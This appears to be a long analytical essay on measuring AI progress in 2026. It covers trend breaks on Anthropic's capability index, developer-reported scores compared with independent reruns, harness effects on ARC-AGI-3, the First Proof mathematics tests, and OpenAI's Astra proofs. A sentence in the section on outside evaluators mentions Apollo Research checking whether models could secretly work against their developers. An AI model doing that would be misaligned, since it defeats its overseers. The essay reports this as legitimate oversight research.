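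There is good reason to distrust the conversion, because few models and benchmarks connect Anthropic's internal scores to the public ones, and the company warns that the two indexes are not directly comparable. But later results on the public index fit Naam's conclusion quite well. Claude Fable 5, which was stronger than Mythos Preview, scored less than a point above GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released in April.

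Mowshowitz accepts the comparison but thinks the Claude-only trend is the right one for forecasting. Mythos Preview presumably shares the weaknesses that held earlier Claude models back on this index, so if it no longer trails, something has changed. The Claude-only trend seems right for judging whether Anthropic has found a better way to build models, while the trend across the whole field seems right for judging whether the world's best AI has arrived early. On the whole-field trend, the case for a step change in general capability was weak.

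Mowshowitz attributes the jump to size. Mythos Preview is larger than the Opus models, so it gained from both scale and the passage of time. He thinks it was on trend after accounting for its size, although the ability to make good use of a larger model was effectively a break in itself. Anthropic instead credits human research, based on interviews with the people involved, and says it cannot publish the details. Both explanations can be true, since somebody has to work out how to train a larger model well.

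Anthropic mainly wanted to know whether AI was speeding up AI development. A slope ratio cannot show this, because a larger computing budget, a human discovery and help from AI would all bend the line in the same way. The company also points out that the bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed. Any speedup in research from Mythos Preview would appear only in the scores of later models.

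### What later models did

Anthropic has since placed several more models on its index. The last column below gives their distance from the pre-Mythos line. For Mythos 5 and Opus 5, this is the distance from a rough extension of that line at 13.6 points a year.

| Model | Date (2026) | Score | 95% interval | Points above the old line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 158.9 | 156.2–162.8 | 5.8 |
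| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | – | – | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | – | – | On the line |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 5 to 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 5 to 6 |

Opus 4.7 landed almost exactly where the old trend predicted. The public index shows a similar result. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* puts the model at 157, one point above Anthropic's February model, while the recent pace would have added nearly three points in those ten weeks. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz takes the return to trend as further evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its size. The return is weaker evidence about whether Mythos Preview accelerated research, because Opus 4.7 came out only nine days later, too soon for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to it.

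Mythos 5 was a better test of whether Mythos Preview had started a compounding acceleration. Anthropic reasons in the Mythos 5 system card that, if it had, Mythos 5 should have been even further ahead of the trend line. Its lead was instead about the same as Mythos Preview's, which looks like the old trend shifted upwards once. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and called the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, though the tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability.

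The argument is sound, but two months is a short time to tell a single shift from a faster pace. Mythos 5 should have scored about 161.2 if there was a single shift, or about 163.4 if the pace had doubled since April. It scored 161.3, almost exactly as expected from a single shift, but its interval includes both values. By July the expected scores were further apart, at roughly 163 and 167. Opus 5 scored 162.1, with an interval that barely includes both. Some of the uncertainty is probably common to all these models and cancels out when we compare them, so the evidence for a single shift is better than the intervals suggest.

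Size explains Opus 5's score less easily. Opus 5 is the first Opus-class model above the old line, and Anthropic cannot statistically distinguish its score from Mythos 5's. The company calls the picture "not conclusive" and does not interpret it as a further change of slope. Anthropic does not disclose model sizes, but if Opus 5 is about as large as earlier Opus models, then smaller models had made the same gain as Mythos Preview within four months, and size alone no longer explains the lead.

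### Thresholds and control runs

Someone who only wants to know whether a model can now do a particular job can use a practical threshold instead of a trend, but thresholds can make steady progress look sudden. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who imagines an AI that starts with an IQ of 100 and gains one point a year. On a benchmark of tasks that require an IQ of 120, it scores zero for almost twenty years and then gets everything right at once.

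Researchers had a similar argument some years ago about "emergent abilities", which seemed to appear abruptly when models reached a certain size. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that these jumps often resulted from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns a point only if all of them are right. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time scores 11%, one at 90% scores 35%, and one at 95% scores 60%. Partial credit for each correct digit would show the gradual improvement.

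The jump is still real to a user who needs all ten digits. Mowshowitz replies to Alexander that tasks above a certain level are sometimes the ones that matter, so a fairly continuous gain can have a discontinuous effect. He thinks this happened with Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws. The model could therefore be both a step change in its effects on computer security and five months ahead of trend in general capability.

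If people choose the threshold after seeing the results, they can make any improvement look like a breakthrough, because there is always some level of difficulty between what the old model could do and what the new one can do. Anthropic fixed thresholds in advance for a set of research tasks by estimating how long a skilled person would need to reach a given score. For speeding up low-level code, a 200-fold speedup corresponds to eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup to forty hours. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 fell just short of the lower threshold and Mythos Preview passed both.

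Even these thresholds proved unreliable. Opus 4.6 had also passed both with Anthropic's experimental scaffold. On a time-series forecasting task, the forty-hour threshold required an error below 5.3. Opus 4.6 missed it with 5.8 and Mythos Preview passed it with 4.55, but Opus 5 missed it with 5.68 despite having a higher general score than either. Mythos Preview also fell short of the threshold that mattered most to Anthropic's safety policy, as the company judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, particularly senior ones.

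Running a second model on the same task as a control avoids the need for any threshold. An outside tester gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five insights. Mythos Preview found four of them and Opus 4.6 found two. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to devise, test and implement the four, and described Mythos Preview as a significant step up. The result is useful because the task was new to both models, but it comes from a single task with the quick, clear feedback that suits AI. The tester also had too little time to let Mythos Preview run all the experiments it could have used.

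Testing models under equal conditions is harder than it sounds. Anthropic has a task in which a model speeds up the training of a small language model, and in June the company discovered that its past runs had used whatever type of processor was available. In the original figures, listed in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, Mythos Preview's speedup was 1.4 times that of Opus 4.6. When Anthropic repeated the test on identical processors, the ratio was 2.0, so the differences in hardware had hidden much of the advance.

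Two models can also use the same budget very differently. In the repeated test, Opus 4.8 averaged a 33-fold speedup, while the older Opus 4.7 averaged 51-fold. Transcripts showed that Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further improvements and judged the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to the best by Opus 4.7, so it apparently still had the ability. A control that compared only average results would have suggested that capability had fallen.

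### Whether capability has a natural unit

Measures based on trends assume that a one-point gain on the index means the same amount of improvement at every level. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this assumption. Physics gives temperature a unit, so an increase from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as one from 20 to 30, but no theory gives capability a unit. If the index stretches or compresses the true scale in unknown ways, an apparent acceleration may come from the index rather than from faster improvement.

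Time horizons show how much the choice of scale can matter. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability is proportional to minutes, Opus 4.6 was a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5 combined. If each doubling counts equally, it was an advance of 1.3 doublings, which is unusual but not absurd. *General capability* favours something like the second reading, partly because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them.

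On a composite index, the distances between models come from the S-shaped curve that converts scores into capability. The method assumes that this curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data would determine only the order of the models, not how far apart they are.

Benchmarks also change along with the models. Researchers introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning in 2024, around the time that developers began to build models for that kind of work. The benchmarks may therefore have shifted towards what the new models did best. *General capability* finds that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, which is what such a shift would produce.

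METR's task collection could have a similar fault. It combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, and progress sped up around when models had finished the short set. If so, the index and the time horizons would not be independent evidence of an acceleration in 2024, because both would have the same kind of fault. The objection also applies to Mythos Preview, since a collection with many hard coding tasks would raise the results of a model that is particularly good at coding.

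*General capability* acknowledges that this case is far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if progress had really accelerated and the method had correctly allowed for steeper benchmarks. The steeper slopes could also arise because most of the tested models are recent and score near the ceiling on old benchmarks, where slopes are hard to estimate.

The exact choice of curve seems to matter little. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about equally well. *General capability* itself calls this part of the problem relatively minor.

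A second reply is mathematical. Let y(t) be the index at time t, and let f be any smooth function that stretches the scale. By the chain rule, the pace on the new scale is

f′(y) × y′(t)

Immediately before and after a breakpoint, y is the same, so f′(y) is the same and cancels out of the slope ratio. Smoothly stretching the scale can therefore bend a trend gradually, but it cannot create a sharp break. A scale can do that only if it has its own break, such as at the boundary between two sets of tasks. This helps only when there are enough models near the breakpoint to distinguish a sharp break from a gradual bend, and Anthropic had one new model after Opus 4.6.

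We can also measure a lead by how long other models take to catch up, which requires only ranking the models. Mythos Preview appeared in early April. On Anthropic's index, Opus 4.8 was still behind it at the end of May, and Opus 5 was ahead of it in July. The Opus series therefore took between two and four months to catch up. This figure does not depend on how much capability a point on the index represents, but it does depend on when Anthropic chose to release its models, and nobody could have calculated it when Mythos Preview launched.

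The objection seems stronger against precise ratios than against rough comparisons. Even *General capability* accepts that people can often tell which of two gaps is larger without a unit of measurement. An outsider can reasonably say that Mythos Preview was a larger step than Opus 4.7, but saying it was 5.8 times as far above the trend would take the index too literally.

### The pace in late 2026

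Eight months after Mythos Preview was announced, we can check the boldest forecasts it inspired. The commentator who derived the 8.6-month figure also calculated that if the jump marked a lasting tripling of the pace, time horizons would double every month instead of every three, and models would handle tasks of several years by the end of 2026. He did not think this likely, and it has not happened. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks.

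A doubling time of 3.6 months is only slightly shorter than the four months METR had found for the period from 2024. At the 3.6-month rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, and a five-month lead would mean a time horizon about 2.6 times as long. An advance can therefore be large in practical terms without any change in the underlying pace.

The public index also shows no sign of a fourfold acceleration. The best model on it now scores 173, according to Epoch AI, compared with 160 for OpenAI's model from early March. At 14 points a year, a 13-point gain would take eleven months, and this one took nine at most. The pace may have risen somewhat, but a two-month difference is well within the uncertainty about the newest models.

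Google DeepMind saw a similar jump in October 2026, when its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend on the company's internal index. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company credited more computing power and organisational investment. It reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. But in an interview that The News International covered at the end of November, Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The index cannot show which account is closer to the truth, because either cause would raise the score.

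## Developers' scores compared with independent tests

Outsiders can check a developer's score by giving the same model the same test. In the cases below, their scores differ from the developer's by anywhere from a fraction of a point to 37 points.

### Repeating the test

Epoch AI compared reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with scores from its own runs. It used one leading model from each of eight developers.

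| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

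Epoch AI then applied a z-test, which divides each difference by the standard error. For GPT-5, z is 1.2 / 2.2 = 0.55. If OpenAI's score came from the same distribution as Epoch AI's, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 59% of the time. By convention, a gap is statistically significant when this probability is below 5%, which requires a z of about 2. The largest gaps, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, had a z of only 1. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation seems to be rare.

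However, the test could easily have missed moderate inflation. OpenAI could have added four points to GPT-5's score without being detected, and the developers of Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 could have added six. The standard errors also seem too large for this purpose, because they include variation from the choice of benchmark questions, even though the developers and Epoch AI used the same questions.

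Testing all the gaps together can reveal a smaller bias than testing each one separately. Mistral had not reported a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third party's score that Mistral had endorsed. The seven scores that developers did report are on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. A paired t-test, which judges the average gap by how much the gaps vary, gives a p-value of about 0.02. Including Mistral's score reduces the average gap to 0.7 points and raises the p-value to about 0.3. Developers' scores may therefore be slightly high, but the difference is too small to change anyone's view of a model. It is roughly what a developer would gain by testing two equally good variants and publishing the better score.

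Repeating a test also cannot reveal every kind of inflation. If GPQA questions leaked into a model's training data, the leak would raise Epoch AI's score as much as the developer's. The comparison also covers only one benchmark, a multiple-choice test on which the software around the model matters little. Llama 4 Maverick passed the comparison. Yet The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal build instead of the public one.

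### One model with two scores

OpenAI's launch post reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. With the benchmark's standard software, the model scores 62.7%, about 37 points lower. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, obtained both figures in its own tests, so the gap is not due to an outsider failing to reproduce OpenAI's result.

A model plays these games turn by turn without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal from what happens. The scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a harness, determines how much the model retains from earlier turns. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six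 levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's score depends heavily on reasoning effort with the standard harness, but hardly at all with the adapter. It scores higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. Astra therefore seems to have lacked memory in the standard test, rather than the ability to work out the games. Extra computing does not explain the gap, because the 99.9% run cost less (about $19,000) than the 62.7% run (about $26,000).

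Both scores can be correct because they measure different things. If capability means what a model can do when it is well set up, the adapter gives the better estimate. It arguably also gives the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking one move ago. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it gives them all the same minimal interface. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

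OpenAI's launch table compares GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC Prize's interactive reasoning benchmark with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score used a custom adapter, whereas Sol's, according to The Next Web, came from the standard harness. The proper comparison is between Astra's 62.7% without the adapter and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model ARC Prize tested when it launched the benchmark scored below 1%.

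A control run of Sol with the adapter would show how much of the 99.9% is due to the new model. Older models may also do well with better software. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, a July model that had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If so, the near-perfect score is weak evidence that Astra is ahead of Opus 5, and only the standard result shows a lead.

### When the model or the test changes

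A repeat test may also use a different version of the model. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10%. This was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI's test had used more computation. Epoch AI had also changed the set of problems. The 25% may have been an accurate score for the December version, which was not available to the public.

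FrontierMath was not fully independent of OpenAI. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to some of its problems and solutions.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on OpenAI's newer version, which uses a separate set of 20 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI warns that some of these flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's conditions. The highest possible score may therefore be well below 100%, so this drop may not be comparable to those of other scores that fell on a second test.

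OpenAI also qualifies Sol's 5.5% score on the new test. The benchmark stopped each attempt after 300 turns, and Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Against that higher score, Astra leads by 27.5 points, still more than its 21.5-point lead on the original test.

At one point the launch post gave 11.5% for Sol. The Next Web reports that *Fortune* analysed archived copies of the post and found that this was one of five figures that changed after publication. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a rival model, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, the scaffold and the run. That is a plausible explanation for some of the changes, but less so for a drop of nearly ten points.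 Two other Anthropic scores went up, so the edits did not all favour Astra. Anyone who cites a launch table should probably keep a copy of it.

### Tests that outsiders fix in advance

In all these cases the developer still chose which results to advertise. Outsiders can remove that choice by selecting the tasks themselves and keeping the answers secret until the test is over.

In February 2026, Abouzaid and ten other mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had solved each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less, but had never posted the answers online or presented them in talks. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February, about a week after the questions. They say that keeping the answers secret eliminates a substantial contamination problem, because no model could have seen them in its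 training data. They did not consider the set a benchmark, since it was small and had no formal grading scheme.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and published all ten attempts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at least six of the proofs had a high chance of being correct, as The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February, lowers the count to at least five. After reading the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians, the company had come to believe that its proof for problem 2 was wrong.

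The share of problems solved is therefore unusually clear, at five or more out of ten, but the number of tries and the amount of human help are much less clear. The model was still in training, and solved two of the problems early on and others later. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry promising strategies. They also asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, passed material between it and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and in some cases picked the best of a few attempts. Pachocki said the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

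The organisers had asked for complete transcripts. OpenAI later added an appendix on how it had prompted the model, but this instead contains patterns and examples that aim to simulate the staff's interactions with the model. The results are good evidence that the model and its helpers could solve research problems within a week, but weaker evidence of what the model could do alone.

Participants collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. But the organisers found some of the proofs nearly impossible to check, and sometimes found it hard to tell how much mathematicians had guided the AI.

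### First Proof's later rounds

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organisers ran every test themselves. They accepted only systems that use publicly available models. Each system received ten new problems at once and had 24 hours to return its proofs without human input. Thirty mathematicians then graded the proofs, which were labelled with random animal names. Each proof had at least two referees and passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

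| System | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (scaffold, mainly ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot (scaffold, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (one prompt per problem) | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (scaffold, Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1 | $1,014 |

On seven of the ten problems, at least one system passed. ProofCouncil produced nothing on one problem because of a technical failure, and the organisers think it would plausibly have passed. UCLA's scaffold passed on the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone, at about 41 times the cost. A technical fault disrupted Momus's run, so its single pass is a poor guide to the underlying model's strength.

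The referees' reports show why such proofs need expert checking. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro easily derived the answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem. On another problem, three systems succeeded by adapting the author's published proof of a similar result, and two of them did not cite it. Keeping solutions unpublished stops models from copying them, but models can still find and adapt published proofs of similar results.

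The organisers' choices also affect the success rate. Before the test, they tried several models on the candidate problems, with a limit of 30 minutes. They dropped two problems for which the models found existing results that led quickly to an answer, and the models solved none of the ten that remained. A model will probably do worse on a set like this than on typical research problems with short proofs. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on a random sample of conjectures by human mathematicians. The success rate is easier to interpret because it applies to the whole collection from which the sample was drawn.

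In the third round, in October, First Proof (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved seven of ten new problems for $36. ProofCouncil, which now used Astra as a base model, solved nine for $1,888. Astra's result is stronger evidence of its mathematical ability than most of its launch scores, because OpenAI chose neither the problems nor the graders. Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where a computer can check a short final answer. Its score on First Proof was lower, but the task was different, since it had to write complete proofs that experts would accept.

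The rise from five problems to seven is weak evidence of how much OpenAI's models improved between June and October. With ten problems in each round, luck could easily produce a difference of two. The problems were also different, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) does not list ChatGPT 5.5 Pro among its systems, so there was no control run. The fall in cost from $117 to $36 is somewhat more informative, though it also depends on the problems.

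### Evaluators inside the companies

First Proof can show what a public model does on ten problems, but not what happened inside a company before launch. Learning that requires access to the company's records. Outside evaluators have often had to accept the developer's conditions to get any access. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication. METR also found that the result depended heavily on its scoring choices, so outside tests of this kind are not necessarily precise.

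In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

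METR has more rights than Anthropic's other evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier.

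People with this kind of access might be able to answer many questions that outsiders can't, such as how many variants the company tested, how many attempts preceded a showcase result, or whether test questions were in the training data. The rule on architecture could still limit what they can publish. For example, METR's staff might find out whether Mythos Preview's jump came mainly from its size, but Anthropic could probably stop them from publishing the figures. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it.

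In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on what each assessment needs, they can access versions of a model from different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring systems. But their tasks concern safety more than capability, and none of them has the specific job of checking the scores OpenAI publishes when it launches a model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo, for instance, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

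The access is also narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that such arrangements have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them. Von Arx's objection seems important for judging capability too, because evaluators are unlikely to ask for the records of a failed experiment they have never heard of.

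Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Readers may therefore have to take some of Apollo's conclusions on trust. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

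If OpenAI declines to confirm something, however, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would learn more from that than from a blank cell in a launch table, because they would know that OpenAI had turned down a specific request.

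## Showcase results: the ten proofs from OpenAI's Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI published proofs for ten long-open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The proofs came from an internal version of Astra, a model that the public could not use until September. People soon disagreed about whether Astra was a step change in mathematics or an ordinary improvement on the models already available, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Only some of the evidence they needed has appeared since then.

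### The announcement

OpenAI announced the results on 1 August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. One lowers the known limit on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. Another proves that non-sofic groups exist. Groups are a common kind of algebraic structure, and non-sofic ones cannot be approximated in a certain way by simpler groups. OpenAI wrote that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

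OpenAI posted 249 pages of manuscripts and a version of every proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), the formal proofs leave no step unproven. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that a computer check doesn't show that the formal statement is the problem mathematicians had in mind, though he thought the results looked good so far. An outsider could therefore conclude almost at once that Astra was able to solve these ten problems.

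It was much harder to conclude anything else, because OpenAI called the ten results "a selection" and did not say how many problems it had tried. It also did not publish the prompts, which Willison (2026) particularly wanted to see.

The cost was also unclear. OpenAI wrote that the total number of tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at Sol's prices. Willison took this to mean $2,000 per problem. Howlett, in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, took it to mean $2,000 for all ten, or about $200 per problem, which is the more natural reading. Either way, the figure seems to exclude the problems that Astra failed to solve. It also excludes the later work of preparing the manuscripts and translating the proofs into Lean.

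Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, soon supplied part of the missing information. He said that the company had tried other major problems without success and had solved none of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. He added that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each problem and could use much more computing power. These failures were therefore weak evidence of Astra's limits.

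The ten successes were themselves only modest evidence of a jump in capability. In May an unreleased OpenAI model had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had since used Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Once models can solve a few problems of this kind, a slightly better model will probably solve ten from a long enough list.

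### How hard the problems were

Howlett reports that specialists found the phrase about a decade without progress misleading for two of the most exciting results, and that OpenAI later changed the wording. The sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, and Miller accuses OpenAI of effectively plagiarising it. The key step in the proof about non-sofic groups combines ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

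Missing citations are a serious matter for the mathematicians concerned, but they don't make the proofs invalid. They suggest that some of the problems were closer to a solution than their age implied. Astra found the right published ideas and combined them, which people had not done.

What a proof shows about a model's strength depends on how much attention the problem had received, as well as how difficult it was. An anonymous insider whom Mowshowitz quotes jokes that AI mathematics is alarming in other people's fields, but that in one's own field the AI has merely beaten Dan, the only person who seriously tried the problem in the last decade. Mowshowitz thinks the ten problems were well defined, had plenty of existing theory to draw on, and had received relatively little work for problems that everyone considered important. A search across many problems would tend to turn up ones like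 these.

Henry Yuen, who studies games in which separated players cooperate using quantum entanglement, had tried an older model on one of the ten problems. In 2016 he proved that the players' chance of winning many copies of a game at once falls at a polynomial rate as the number of copies grows, and he left open whether it falls exponentially. Astra proved that it does. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that the proof starts where his 2016 paper left off and uses techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably know. About a month earlier he had given the same problem to GPT-5.5, the model before Sol, and it "didn't make very much progress".

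This was the closest thing to a comparison with an older OpenAI model that first weekend, and it suggested a real advance. But it was one informal attempt on one problem, probably with far less effort than OpenAI had put in, and the evidence soon looked even weaker.

### Alpöge's control run

After OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, gave the ten problems to Fable, a model that was already public, and within 24 hours he reported that it had solved five of them. He said the set-up was fully autonomous, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and that he had taken further precautions against leaks.

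The five were problems 4 to 8. If he followed the order of OpenAI's list, they are Connes's rigidity conjecture, the lower bounds for arithmetic circuits, Yuen's problem about quantum games, the hardness of a lattice problem, and Ehrhart's conjecture about the volume of convex bodies. The two models found basically the same argument only for Ehrhart's conjecture. This is good evidence that Fable was not copying, since the arguments would have matched more often if OpenAI's proofs had leaked.

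Yuen's problem is on that list, so his failure with GPT-5.5 did not show that the problem required Astra. Mowshowitz reports that other people used the ordinary chat interfaces to get both Sol and Fable to prove that non-sofic groups exist. OpenAI's proof was already public by then, so a run with web access would be weak evidence that the models could find a proof themselves. Still, public models had now solved as many as six of the ten problems.

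Alpöge's test falls short of a control run in three ways. He could not match OpenAI's prompts and budget, because OpenAI had not published them. Fable is a rival's model rather than Astra's predecessor, so its results are better evidence of whether Astra was ahead of the field than of how far OpenAI had advanced since Sol. Alpöge's employer also had an obvious interest in the outcome, though that matters less when the result is a proof others can check.

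### Why five out of ten is hard to interpret

OpenAI chose the ten problems because Astra had solved them, so reading the result as 10 to 5 in Astra's favour is unfair to Fable. If Astra's successes involved some luck, it might not solve all ten on a second attempt.

Two hypothetical cases illustrate this. In the first, Astra and Fable are equally good, and each has an even chance of solving any one of 20 problems on OpenAI's list and no chance at any others. In the second, Astra is certain to solve ten problems on the list, Fable has an even chance at each of those ten, and neither can solve the rest.

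| | Astra, whole list | Fable, whole list | Fable, on the ten that Astra solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good models | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Astra twice as successful | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Alpöge would expect the same result either way. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to run Fable on the problems Astra failed to solve, or run Astra again on the ten it had solved. Only OpenAI could have done either, since nobody else had the model or the full list of problems. Running Astra again would have cost about $2,000, at $200 a problem.

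Another bias works in Fable's favour. Alpöge knew that an AI model could solve each of the ten problems, so he knew where to spend his effort. Suppose that a model has a 5% chance of solving each of these ten problems per try and no chance of solving 490 others. A tester who tries all 500 problems once should expect half a solution on average, while one who knows which ten to work on and tries each 14 times should expect about five solutions from 140 tries. The second tester's results would make the model look much stronger, even though it is the same model.

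Knowing the answer to a problem also makes it easier to solve. Mathematicians working on an open conjecture have to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, and OpenAI had just announced that Connes's conjecture is false. For the arithmetic results, it had announced the size of the new bound, which gives a solver a target. A generic prompt contains no hints about method, but the problem statement can still reveal the answer. Whether it did here depends on how Alpöge worded the problems.

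These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody could say which was larger. But the control run established that Fable could solve five problems that few people would have expected it to solve a week earlier.

### The August readings

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, took the control run as vindication. In *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics* he objects that OpenAI had given "a numerator without a denominator". He writes that Astra was obviously an advance to some degree, but perhaps only an incremental one. He suggests that the real achievement may have been finding which open problems can be solved by a certain kind of search and checking, and that a person probably had the idea for that search.

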